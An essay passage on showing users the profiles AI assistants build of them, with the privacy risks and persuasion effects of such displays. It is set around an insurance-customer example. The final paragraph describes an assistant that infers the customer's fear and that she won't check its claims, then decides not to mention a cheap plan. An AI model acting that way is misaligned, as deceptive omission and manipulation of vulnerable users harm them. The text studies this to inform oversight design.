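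A fuller display would let people correct factual errors as well as assumptions about what they want. Cheng and colleagues asked crowdworkers what kind of support people wanted when they asked questions that implicitly sought reassurance. The workers expected the aim to be reassurance or emotional support 94 percent of the time when they imagined the questions being put to a person, but 58 percent of the time when they imagined asking an AI system. A user who wanted a straight answer could say so once, instead of receiving comfort in every conversation. The workers only imagined these exchanges, so their answers may differ from what they would prefer in practice.

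*From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization* (2026) proposes that users should be able to see what they stated and what a system inferred, and to control how long and in which settings it keeps each item. The insurance customer's page might list her fear of hospital bills as stated and her trust in the assistant as inferred. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) goes further and proposes a tool called Latent Mirror, which would link an inference to the past conversations behind it and let the user change the corresponding activity in the network.

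Deleting a line from the user model may not be enough. When Priyanshu and colleagues blocked information about users' employment, GPT-5.5's gap in insurance prices grew from $122 to $171 a month, because the model relied more on the financial information that remained. Blocking the financial information nearly eliminated the gap for flights. If the customer deleted "anxious" from her page but the assistant could still read her emails about hospital bills, it could easily infer again that she was anxious.

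The display also creates a privacy risk. A partner, employer or thief who gets into someone's account would find a short summary of the user's fears instead of piecing it together from months of chats. Quoting old conversations to explain each inference would expose even more. Hiding the description from everyone but the user would reduce this risk, but would also keep out an independent monitor who might notice a pattern that no single user could see.

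Reading an assistant's description of them can also influence users. Someone who reads that an assistant considers them anxious may become more anxious, or may feel understood and trust the assistant more. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) cites earlier studies in which text explanations increased trust in AI, and presentation affected trust more than correctness did. A company could therefore use a warm, flattering description as a sales technique. Nobody appears to have measured the effect of reading such a description on later persuasion.

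*Surfacing Neural Activations* studied a different display, which shows users signs of how the chatbot's behavior is changing over a long conversation. The display helped people judge that drift more accurately. This kind of information would probably be more useful to the insurance customer than a description of herself. A page that showed only the user model might give her some warning, since the fear trace includes the belief that she won't check what the assistant tells her. But it wouldn't show the decision not to mention the cheap plan, because that decision is part of the assistant's strategy, not its description of her.
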